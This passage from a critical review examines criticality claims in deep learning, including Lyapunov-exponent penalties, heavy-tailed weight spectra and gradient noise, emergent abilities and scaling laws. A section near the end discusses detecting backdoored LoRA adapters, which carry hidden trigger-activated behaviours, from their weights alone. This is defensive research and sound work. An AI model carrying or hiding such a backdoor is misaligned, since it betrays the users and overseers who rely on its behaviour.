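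This comparison holds architecture and depth fixed but changes many other things. Lightrun's *Improve the accuracy of Classification models by using SOTA recipes and primitives*, a copy of the project's public discussion, lists much longer training, blended and partly erased images, averaged weights and label smoothing. Label smoothing directly limits what Vock and Meisel measure. With smoothing of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the ideal output gives the correct class a probability of 0.9001 and every other class 0.0001, so the gap between their raw scores is ln 9,001, or about 9.1. Without smoothing, the ideal gap is infinite, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Smaller scores tend to change less when the input changes, which lowers Λ. The new recipe could therefore improve accuracy and lower Λ without either causing the other.

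The main text and methods don't describe a control with untrained or shuffled weights. Measuring the same 80 architectures with random weights would show how much of the association exists before training. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would show whether the association depends on their arrangement or only on their sizes.

### Training with a criticality penalty

Vock and Meisel went beyond correlations by adding a penalty to the loss, proportional to the squared difference between the network's Lyapunov exponent and a target. They trained a small network on handwritten digits. Ordinary training left the exponent positive. The penalty moved it close to zero and improved accuracy on unseen digits with all four standard ways of setting the initial weights. They also tried targets of −0.2 and 0.2, but accuracy was highest near zero, provided the penalty was not too strong.

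An intervention like this is much better evidence than the history of 80 classifiers, because the year, the data and the architecture stay the same. It shows that the penalty helps, but not that it helps because zero is a critical point. Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so halving every output changes no classification. But it halves Λ, which in a network with three layers of weights lowers the exponent by (ln 2)/3, or 0.23, more than the distance between the targets. In such a shallow network, zero does not separate two kinds of behaviour.

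The penalty more likely helps by keeping the network from overreacting to small changes in the image. Many regularisers, methods that discourage needlessly extreme solutions, do something similar. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a penalty that only suppresses large exponents, with no critical target. It made networks more resistant to adversarial inputs. Vock and Meisel do not report a comparison with weight decay, dropout or a direct penalty on Λ. If one of these gave the same improvement while the exponent stayed away from zero, the critical target would be unnecessary.

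### Continual learning and model collapse

Networks trained on one task after another gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. Vock and Meisel trained a network on 2,000 successive tasks, each requiring it to tell two classes of photograph apart. Under ordinary training, accuracy fell and the exponent rose. The criticality penalty prevented much of the drop in accuracy, but continual backpropagation, an existing method that resets a few little-used units, worked equally well.

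When Vock and Meisel plotted accuracy against the exponent, the results of both methods fell on a single curve. They conclude that distance to criticality controls accuracy in both. The shared curve makes the exponent a good summary of the network's condition. But resetting units also removes large weights, so plotting accuracy against weight size or output size might give an equally good curve. Adjusting weight decay to produce the same exponents would test this. If the resulting accuracies did not lie on the original curve, the exponent could not be what controls accuracy.

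Model collapse is the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier models. Vock and Meisel trained an image generator on handwritten digits, then trained 39 more generations, each on images from the one before. Around generation 25, the generator began producing nearly identical images. A classifier trained on the final generation's output was 10 percent accurate, which is chance level. With the criticality penalty, its accuracy was 94.7 percent.

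This effect is far too large to dismiss, but it may not depend on criticality. A generator that produces the same image from every starting point has Λ = 0, and its exponent is minus infinity. The drop into the "subcritical" range is therefore the collapse itself, measured differently. The penalty becomes infinite when Λ = 0, so it directly forbids constant output. A penalty on low variation between images might work just as well.

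The timing also fits the theory poorly. Without the penalty, the exponent started above zero and came closest to zero between generations 15 and 25, just before the collapse, so being near the critical value did not prevent it. A falling exponent might still be a useful warning of collapse, but it would have to come earlier than any warning from the variation between images, which is much easier to measure.

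### A local rule for self-tuning

The penalty requires someone to measure the whole network and set a target. Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, asked whether units could tune themselves instead. In their rule, a unit strengthens some of its incoming connections if its output varies less across a batch of images than the average input pixel, and weakens some if it varies more. Networks with nine hidden layers started with anything from very weak to very strong connections, and all reached the same state, with equal input and output activity and an exponent near zero.

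The feedback does push the network toward criticality from both sides, as a claim of self-tuning requires, but the critical state is nearly built into the rule. Every layer has the same target, the activity of the input, and when every layer meets it, activity neither grows nor shrinks as it passes through the network. In the sandpile, by contrast, no rule specifies the critical density.

Vock and Meisel combined the rule with ordinary training on handwritten digits. Ordinary training alone gave the highest accuracy, although it drove the exponent well above zero. Stronger self-tuning kept the network closer to criticality but made it less accurate. They attribute this to a conflict between the two kinds of update, which tended to change the weights in different directions.

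That explanation is plausible, because a rule that ignores the task can damage what the network has learned. Random weight changes of the same size would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from disruption alone. Even so, the 2025 penalty and the 2026 rule both moved the exponent towards zero, yet the penalty raised accuracy on the same kind of images and the rule lowered it, so how the exponent is moved evidently matters more than how close it gets to zero.

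## Heavy-tailed weights and gradient noise

The exponents in the previous section came from running signals through networks. Other researchers examine only a trained network's weights, or the random noise in its training, and draw conclusions from how slowly the tail of a distribution falls.

### The eigenvalues of a layer

A layer's weights form a matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M. The M eigenvalues of WᵀW/N measure how strongly the layer amplifies each of M independent input patterns. Before training, the weights are independent random numbers. If they have variance 1, nearly all the eigenvalues of a large matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which runs from (1 − √(M/N))² to (1 + √(M/N))², or from 0 to 4 for a square matrix.

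Training makes the weights depend on one another, and some eigenvalues grow past the upper limit. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney argued that in large modern networks these eigenvalues form a heavy tail, where the frequency of eigenvalues of size λ falls roughly as λ^(−α_W). In their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, a smaller α_W is a sign that the layer has captured more of the correlations in its training data, and the best layers should have values close to 2.

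Martin's software, WeightWatcher, estimates α_W with the method of Clauset and colleagues. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports results for nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 network designs. For 70 to 80 percent of the matrices, α_W was between 2 and 4, but the full range was from about 1.5 to 10 or more. This range is wide for a theory that appeals to universality, since systems of the same type share their exponents at a critical point.

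### Predicting accuracy without data

If α_W tracks quality, people could judge a downloaded model without test data. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested this on hundreds of published models. To compare good models, they multiplied each layer's α_W by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averaged over layers. They compared this average with two simpler measures of the size of the weights: the Frobenius norm, which depends on the sum of all the eigenvalues, and the spectral norm, which depends on the largest one.

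The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when a straight line predicts the error rates of image classifiers from each measure.

| Series | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted α_W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The weighted exponent did best on both sets of ResNets, and the spectral norm did best on the other two series. This was an easy test because in the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet series, the shallowest model was the least accurate and the deepest was the most accurate. Counting layers would therefore also predict much of the ranking.

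The broader comparison covers only 108 of more than 400 models, because Martin and colleagues included only architectures with at least five data points and a positive correlation with test error. This selection is a more serious problem, because the results cannot show how often the correlation is negative. Even among the included models, the typical error averaged 4.58 for the weighted exponent, 4.84 for the Frobenius norm and 5.57 for the spectral norm, and these differences are small compared with a standard deviation of about 9.

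The plain exponent, α_W, was a better indicator of a poorly trained model. OpenAI's first GPT has the same number of layers as GPT2-small, but Martin and colleagues describe its training data as deficient. Its α_W reached 12 in some layers, while GPT2-small's stayed at or below 6. The norms and the weighted exponent were both lower for the first GPT, which would wrongly suggest that it was the better model (the weighted exponent was 7.01, against 9.62 for GPT2-small). This evidence for α_W comes from one pair of models, and someone who did not already know which was worse would not have known whether to trust the plain or the weighted exponent. Martin and colleagues also write that the average α_W falls as GPT2 models get larger, but the values they give for the three larger models are 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81.

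Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, studied a more varied set of about 150 image classifiers. Among models of the same depth, more accurate ones had a lower α_W. When they pooled models of different depths, the trend reversed in one of the two tasks. α_W may therefore help in choosing between training settings for one design, but it can mislead when the designs differ.

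*Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test on language. They compared 28 measures on 360 translation models they trained and 51 published language models. Measures of the tail's shape predicted test performance better than norms did. Many of the competing measures were designed to predict the gap between training and test error rather than test performance. A model with 10 percent training error and 12 percent test error has a smaller gap than one with 2 and 8 percent, but does worse on the test. Martin and Mahoney are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent replication.

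### Is the tail a power law?

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested the theory independently. They checked whether the slope on a log-log plot stayed constant along the tail and ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They rejected a power law in six of eight cases. Most of the spectrum still matched random-matrix predictions after training, and only the largest eigenvalues showed signs of learning. They concluded that the fitted exponent is a heuristic for describing spectra, not a genuine property of the tail.

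Several of these networks were small and classified only about 55 percent of test images correctly, whereas the theory predicts heavy tails in large, well-trained models. But AlexNet, one of the networks the theory was originally based on, also failed. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) attribute one negative result in this literature to not estimating the exponent and the start of the tail together. Thamm and colleagues used the method of Clauset and colleagues, which estimates both, so that explanation does not apply to their p-values.

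The two sides disagree less about truncated power laws, which have an exponential cut-off. Thamm and colleagues found that a truncated power law fitted a layer of VGG19 better than a pure one, and Martin and Hinrichs accept that this sometimes happens. But a cut-off makes the fitted exponent depend on where the fit starts. If the density is proportional to λ^(−2)e^(−λ/10), the local exponent is 2 + λ/10, which is 2.5 at λ = 5 and 4 at λ = 20. Martin and Hinrichs show a VGG19 layer for which two different starting points fit almost equally well.

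The matrix's shape also affects the exponent. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, point out that long, narrow matrices have narrower spectra even when their weights are random, which makes α_W too high. They estimate the exponent from the k largest eigenvalues, with k chosen by the analyst. If k is half of all the eigenvalues, the Marchenko–Pastur formula gives an exponent of about 2.1 for a square matrix of random weights and about 3.8 for a 512 by 100 one. The square layer would look almost ideal and the other much worse, although both are untrained. WeightWatcher searches for the start of the tail to avoid fitting the random part, but this works only if it picks correctly between starting points like the two in VGG19.

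Hu and colleagues corrected for shape by cutting every matrix into overlapping blocks of the same proportions and pooling the blocks' eigenvalues. They used the corrected exponent to decide how many weights to delete from each layer of a language model. With 70 percent of its weights deleted, LLaMA-13B had a perplexity of 414, compared with 2,029 under an earlier method that used the uncorrected exponent. A perplexity of 414 is equivalent to choosing among 414 equally likely tokens, so the model was still badly damaged, but the improvement shows that correcting for shape makes the exponent more useful for this decision.

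### Where the tails come from

Martin and Hinrichs try to derive the theory from a standard model in which one network learns to imitate another. The derivation gives a second condition for an ideal layer, that the eigenvalues in its tail multiply to 1. They found that this condition coincided with α_W = 2 in a small three-layer network and in large published models. The agreement is interesting because the product depends on the overall scale of the weights and α_W does not. The product therefore also depends on how the analyst normalises the weights, and making every weight 10 percent larger would multiply the product of 50 eigenvalues by nearly 14,000.

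They also suggest that α_W = 2 marks a phase boundary between generalisation and overfitting. Their evidence includes memory effects resembling hysteresis in layers with α_W below 2. But hysteresis is typical of first-order transitions, whereas critical exponents belong to continuous ones. A better test would check whether the change at α_W = 2 gets sharper as layer size increases.

The eigenvalues of trained layers have heavy tails, but the individual weights do not. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) uses this observation as evidence against explanations that produce heavy-tailed weights, including one that it connects with self-organised criticality.

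In that explanation, each training step multiplies a weight by a random factor and adds a small random amount. If the factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, and the share of weights larger than x falls as x^(−c), then one step multiplies that share by the average of 0.5^c and 1.5^c. The share stays the same only if this average is 1, which gives c = 1. Repeated multiplication therefore produces a power law even though no single step is large. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) showed that this can happen to weights during training, but left proving the same for eigenvalues to future work.

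Heavy tails in the weights could also come from heavy-tailed correlations in the training data. Hodgkinson and colleagues object that different architectures trained on the same data would then have similar exponents, but they don't. Their model combines correlations in the data with structure imposed by the network and the training process. It produces a power law with an exponential cut-off without requiring the network to be near a critical point.

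The optimiser also affects the weight spectrum. In one experiment in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022), gradient descent on the whole dataset left the spectrum unchanged, small batches added one large eigenvalue, and the Adam optimiser produced a heavy tail. The network with the heavy tail also did best on new data. The three runs used very different step sizes, so batch size may not explain the differences. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which large steps on the whole dataset, with no gradient noise, eventually produced heavy tails. It also reports that tails appearing at step 5 and at step 190 can end with similar exponents, so the final exponent is weak evidence of how the tail arose.

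### Noise that jumps

The second claim is about gradient noise, which is the error stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes by estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Researchers often assume that this noise is Gaussian, because the average of many independent numbers with finite variance roughly follows a bell curve. *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban, 2019) proposed that the noise follows an α-stable distribution instead.

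α-stable distributions are what sums approach when the variance is infinite. Their density falls as 1/|x|^(α_N + 1), where α_N is the tail index. At α_N = 2 the distribution is Gaussian, and below 2 the tail is a power law. Averaging then removes noise more slowly. A batch of 64 examples reduces the spread of Gaussian noise by a factor of 8, but at α_N = 1.5 only by 64^(1/3), or 4.

Heavy-tailed gradient noise could explain why training seems to settle in wide valleys of the loss, which many researchers associate with good performance on new data. With Gaussian noise, training has to climb out of a valley in small steps, and the expected time to escape grows exponentially with the valley's depth. With heavy-tailed noise, one large jump is enough. The chance of a jump longer than the valley's width w falls as w^(−α_N), so the expected time to escape grows as w^(α_N), whatever the depth. At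 α_N = 1.5, training would stay eight times as long in a valley four times as wide.

Şimşekli and colleagues measured the noise in fully connected and convolutional networks on three image datasets and found heavy tails in every setting. Larger batches hardly changed the tail index, α_N. In most settings, α_N dropped early in training, and accuracy jumped when α_N was at its lowest. A longer follow-up, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), linked the tail index to how fast training converges.

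### Objections to the noise measurements

The variance of gradient noise cannot be infinite. For any given weights, a finite training set has a largest gradient, so the noise can follow a power law only up to some limit.

The analysis also assumes that the noise has the same tail index and scale for every weight, so it treats values from different weights as samples from one distribution. If the scales differ, pooling the values creates a heavy tail. Suppose the noise is Gaussian for every weight, with a standard deviation of 1 for nine-tenths of the weights and 10 for the rest. About 3.2 percent of the pooled values then lie more than three pooled standard deviations from zero, 12 times as many as for a single Gaussian. Larger batches would shrink both scales by the same factor and leave the shape of the pooled distribution unchanged, so pooling could also explain why batch size hardly affected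 α_N.

*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) applied four tests and found light tails in every case. One test measured the average amount by which noise values above a threshold exceed it. For a power law, this excess grows as the threshold rises, but here it fell. The paper also points out that light-tailed noise is compatible with heavy-tailed weights, as in the example of repeated multiplication.

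Whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed may depend on the model. *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2019) found heavy-tailed noise in BERT, a language model, but not in ResNet50, an image classifier. It measured the length of the noise vector for each batch, so the objection about pooling different weights does not apply. However, it took these measurements before training, so they do not show how the noise behaves later. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy-tailed noise during training of a small language model, but it estimated the tail index with Şimşekli and colleagues' method, so the result may share that method's weaknesses.

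Finding that gradient noise is heavy-tailed would still not prove that jumps lead training to wide valleys. Cohen and colleagues found that when training uses the whole dataset, curvature stays near 2/η, where η is the step size. A large step size can therefore keep training out of narrow valleys without any noise. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* and *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) study what happens when heavy-tailed noise is added on purpose. Such experiments can show whether jumps help, but not whether they occur in ordinary training.

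### Prediction and mechanism

A fitted exponent can be a useful predictor even if the physical explanation for it is wrong. α_W could help engineers choose between models or decide which layers to prune even if no layer followed a true power law. To show this, researchers should choose the measure and the fitting rule in advance, then use them to rank models that weren't used to develop them. α_W would also have to predict better than norms and depth.

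The claim about gradient noise needs different evidence because it concerns what causes training to find wide valleys. Even if α_N predicted accuracy perfectly, the explanation would fail if training never jumped out of narrow valleys. Researchers would need to measure the noise separately for each weight, check how it shrinks as batch size grows, and observe whether training leaves narrow valleys in single large steps.

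People who only want predictions also benefit from knowing the mechanism, because it helps them judge when a correlation will fail. Otherwise, they have to find the exceptions by trial and error, as Martin and Mahoney did when they pooled networks of different depths.

### Detecting unsafe models

Evidence that α_W or α_N can identify an unsafe model is hard to find. The closest work looks for backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) in LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that change a language model's weights. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computed five statistics from the spectrum of each of four weight changes and trained a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers. In three model families, the classifier separated clean from poisoned adapters with 100 percent accuracy on adapters not used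 in its training.

Other results are less consistent. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested individual features of the weights on three base models. A feature based on the Frobenius norm ranked a random poisoned adapter above a random clean one 98 percent of the time on the first model, 68 percent on the second and 100 percent on the third, where chance is 50 percent. The perfect score came from only three clean and three poisoned adapters. With so few, a useless feature would separate the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, and the study tried several features, which raises the chance that at least one would do so.

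These detectors learn from examples of poisoned adapters and do not depend on any theory of criticality. A tail exponent would be poorly suited to the task, because the update from a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 non-zero eigenvalues, too few for a reliable fit. Whole models pose a more basic problem, because α_W is supposed to measure how well a layer has captured the correlations in its training data, so a model that has thoroughly learned a harmful behaviour could score as well as a safe one.

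## Sudden jumps in ability as models grow

Avalanches, Lyapunov exponents and heavy tails each describe a single network. Researchers also speak of phase transitions when they compare language models of different sizes, because some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. If they do, the first model large enough to have a dangerous ability could surprise its developers.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example is arithmetic, tested with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training compute grew by several powers of ten. Scores then jumped in the model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which took about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations to train. For Google's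 LaMDA models, the jump came at 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 operations.

Wei and colleagues describe these sudden jumps in ability as a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. *Emergence* (2025) calls the phase transition "more than just a physics metaphor". But in physics, a phase transition need not be surprising. The temperature at which water freezes, for example, is well known. A phase transition would also get sharper in larger systems, but Wei and colleagues' curves cannot show whether these jumps do, because model size and compute rise together along them.

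The curves do show that a model's failure at a task is weak evidence that larger models will fail too. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meaning in context, even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. PaLM, which has the same general design, beat chance with 540 billion parameters.

### How a metric can create a jump

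Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a test counts a 30-token answer as correct only if every token is right, and each token is independently right with probability p. The share of correct answers is then p^30.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers with all 30 tokens right |
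|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the number of mistakes but multiplies the score, p^30, by about five. At 0.80, a model would probably get every question wrong on a 100-question test, so the ability would look absent. Yet p^30 rises smoothly with p and has no threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, so the formula is only approximate.

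"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can come from how answers are scored. It used four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models grew, performance on longer answers jumped when scored by exact matches, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by how many tokens needed correcting. On a larger set of questions, even the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, gave exact answers more often than chance.

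Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of the jumps that Wei had listed there appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the correct option gets the highest probability. This figure needs to be compared with the share of all results that used those two metrics, and would mean little if that share were 90 percent. Re-scoring is better evidence. LaMDA's jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

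Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. The error of networks that compress and reconstruct photographs fell smoothly with size, but the share of photographs reconstructed to within a fixed error rose abruptly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also seemed to jump when they were given credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly. These networks serve as a null model, and they meet the criterion that people had used to identify emergent abilities.

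The choice of metric explains sudden jumps less well on multiple-choice tests than on tasks with long answers. A cut-off makes the score on a single question jump, but a test averages over many questions. If the questions differ in difficulty, models will start getting them right at different sizes, and the average will rise gradually. The average rises suddenly only if models start getting many questions right at about the same size, which the metric alone does not explain. Wei and colleagues had already argued that exact-match scoring can hide steady progress but cannot fully explain jumps on classification tasks.

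Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper is more careful and explicitly does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and plotted their test scores against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight of 12 datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all began to improve on these four at about that loss.

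On the exams, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, also improved before the threshold, but it can improve without any gain in knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random with full confidence averages 1.5, while one that assigns each option a probability of 25 percent scores 0.75.

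This is good evidence that the metric does not create every threshold, but weaker evidence for a phase transition. Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, much as magnetisation grows below the critical temperature, but many curves have that shape. Du and colleagues did not identify what changes inside the models at that point.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a clearer case, a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. The limit remains whatever metric is used. It comes from the number of steps the task requires, not from the collective behaviour of many units, so this threshold is not a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

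A smooth change can also matter as much as a sudden one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer metric shows steady progress, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) replies that this depends partly on what it means to master the task. Suppose a cyberattack takes 30 steps and any mistake ends it. The last column of the table gives its chance of success, and a successful attack does the same harm even if accuracy per step rose smoothly. If the attacker can notice a failed step and retry it once, an accuracy of 0.90 per step becomes 0.99, and the chance of success rises from 4 percent to 74 percent with no change in the model.

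### Averages that hide two outcomes

Most scaling curves show one model at each size, because large models are expensive to train. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. For one task, adding numbers longer than any in the training data, they used 200 seeds at each model size.

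At many model sizes, some runs learned to add longer numbers and others did not, so the results fell into two clusters. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once successful runs outnumbered failed ones. Someone who trained one model per size could therefore see either a jump or a smooth curve, depending on the seeds. Averaging over runs does not solve this, because the average can be a score that no run achieves. If 30 percent of runs score 90 and the rest score 0, the average is 27.

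The clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the metric did not create them. These results count against both sides of the dispute, because individual models either learn the skill or fail to, but no single size separates those that learn it from those that fail. The second cluster appeared abruptly, at three layers or two attention heads per layer, but successful runs were a majority only at larger sizes.

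Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models 80 times, so they reset the last part of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, with 80 random seeds and continued training each copy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two clusters, while the 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently scored around chance or above. The lower cluster scored near zero, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because those models had not learned to answer in the required format. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how models learn a format than about how they acquire knowledge.

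Two clusters of outcomes near a threshold would fit a first-order transition better than a critical point, because two phases can coexist at a first-order transition, as water and ice do at the melting temperature. To make that case, researchers would have to show that the range of settings with mixed outcomes narrows predictably as the system grows.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar variation in complete language models. The study trained models from ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared suddenly during training, together with particular attention patterns. Copying those patterns into an earlier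 version of the same model recovered most of the ability. This is direct evidence of a mechanism, and it does not rely on the idea of a phase transition.

### Smooth loss and shifting exponents

The average loss shows no comparable jumps. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that it falls as a power of model size, amount of data or compute, whichever is the bottleneck. This kind of power law relates two quantities rather than describing how often events of each size occur. The exponent for model size was 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by about 5% (2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95).

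A curve like this lets researchers interpolate between model sizes they have already trained and extrapolate cautiously beyond them. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their equations would contradict each other at around 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but within two years Google DeepMind used 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train Gopher.

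Developers use these laws to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget, a larger N means a smaller D. At the best division, a small shift in either direction leaves the loss unchanged, which requires aA/N^a = bB/D^b. N^a is then proportional to D^b, and the best N grows with compute C as C^(b/(a+b)).

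Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated this exponent in two ways that did not use the formula. Later, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula.

| Estimate | Exponent of best model size | Increase in best model size for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 29 times |
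| Hoffmann and colleagues, from training curves | 0.50 | 10 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, from fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 10 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, from the formula | 0.46 | 8 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, from the formula | 0.51 | 11 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their estimate by training Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on about four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. This result supports their estimate much more strongly than the quality of the fit does, because the prediction could have failed.

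Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap between the exponents 0.73 and 0.50 to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song simulated data from Hoffmann and colleagues' law at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used, left out the same parameters, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Without those parameters, the true relation is not a power law, but a power law fits it well over a limited range.

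In their re-analysis, Besiroglu and colleagues found a different kind of error. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, which shifted the exponent and made it look far too precise. Their reported interval was 0.001 wide, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval was about 50 times wider. The original fit also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the new one implied about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check and again found an exponent near 0.50 with a much wider interval. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the practical advice, although the exponent is less certain than Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

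### Why a good fit does not identify a mechanism

Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law and hoped that someone would find the underlying "statistical mechanics". The exponents are a poor guide to that theory because they depend on the formula being fitted. Kaplan and colleagues fitted loss against compute with no minimum loss and got an exponent of 0.057, while Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives about 0.178 once the minimum loss E is subtracted. If E is 1.8, the two curves have the same slope on log-log axes at a loss of about 2.65, so they are hard to tell apart over a short range near that point.

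Sudden learning can also produce a smooth law. In a simplified version of a model by Michaud and colleagues, text requires the kth most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.1), and a network learns each skill all at once, in order from most to least common. After n skills, the remaining loss is proportional to the sum of k^(−1.1) over all k above n, which is about 10n^(−0.1). The loss follows a power law because the skill frequencies do, and the model has no critical point. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with abrupt changes in particular abilities, as Kaplan and colleagues warned.

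### Forecasting dangerous abilities in 2026

The dispute is unsettled. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists when the metric, prompt or subset of questions changes, and whether a mechanism explains it.

Forecasters usually have to predict the loss from compute, then the ability from the loss. Even the first step is uncertain far beyond the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) re-examined four published sets of training runs and found curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that difference comes from imperfect fitting, which better software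 can reduce. But in a simulated example, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of good fits instead of a single curve.

The second step amplifies small errors. If a forecast puts accuracy per step between 0.95 and 0.99, the chance of completing a 30-step task ranges from 21 to 74 percent. Some abilities, like those that Du and colleagues found, appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, and test scores from models that have not reached the threshold do not show where it is. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest predicting both the chance that a training run near such a threshold acquires the ability and how well the model performs if it does. If a developer trains one large model and finds no dangerous ability, another run of the same size could still produce one.

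Model size is also an unreliable warning of a jump in ability. GPT-3 beat chance on MMLU only at 175 billion parameters, but Chinchilla did so at 70 billion. Du and colleagues note that a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, trained on more data than GPT-3, outperformed it on the same exam.

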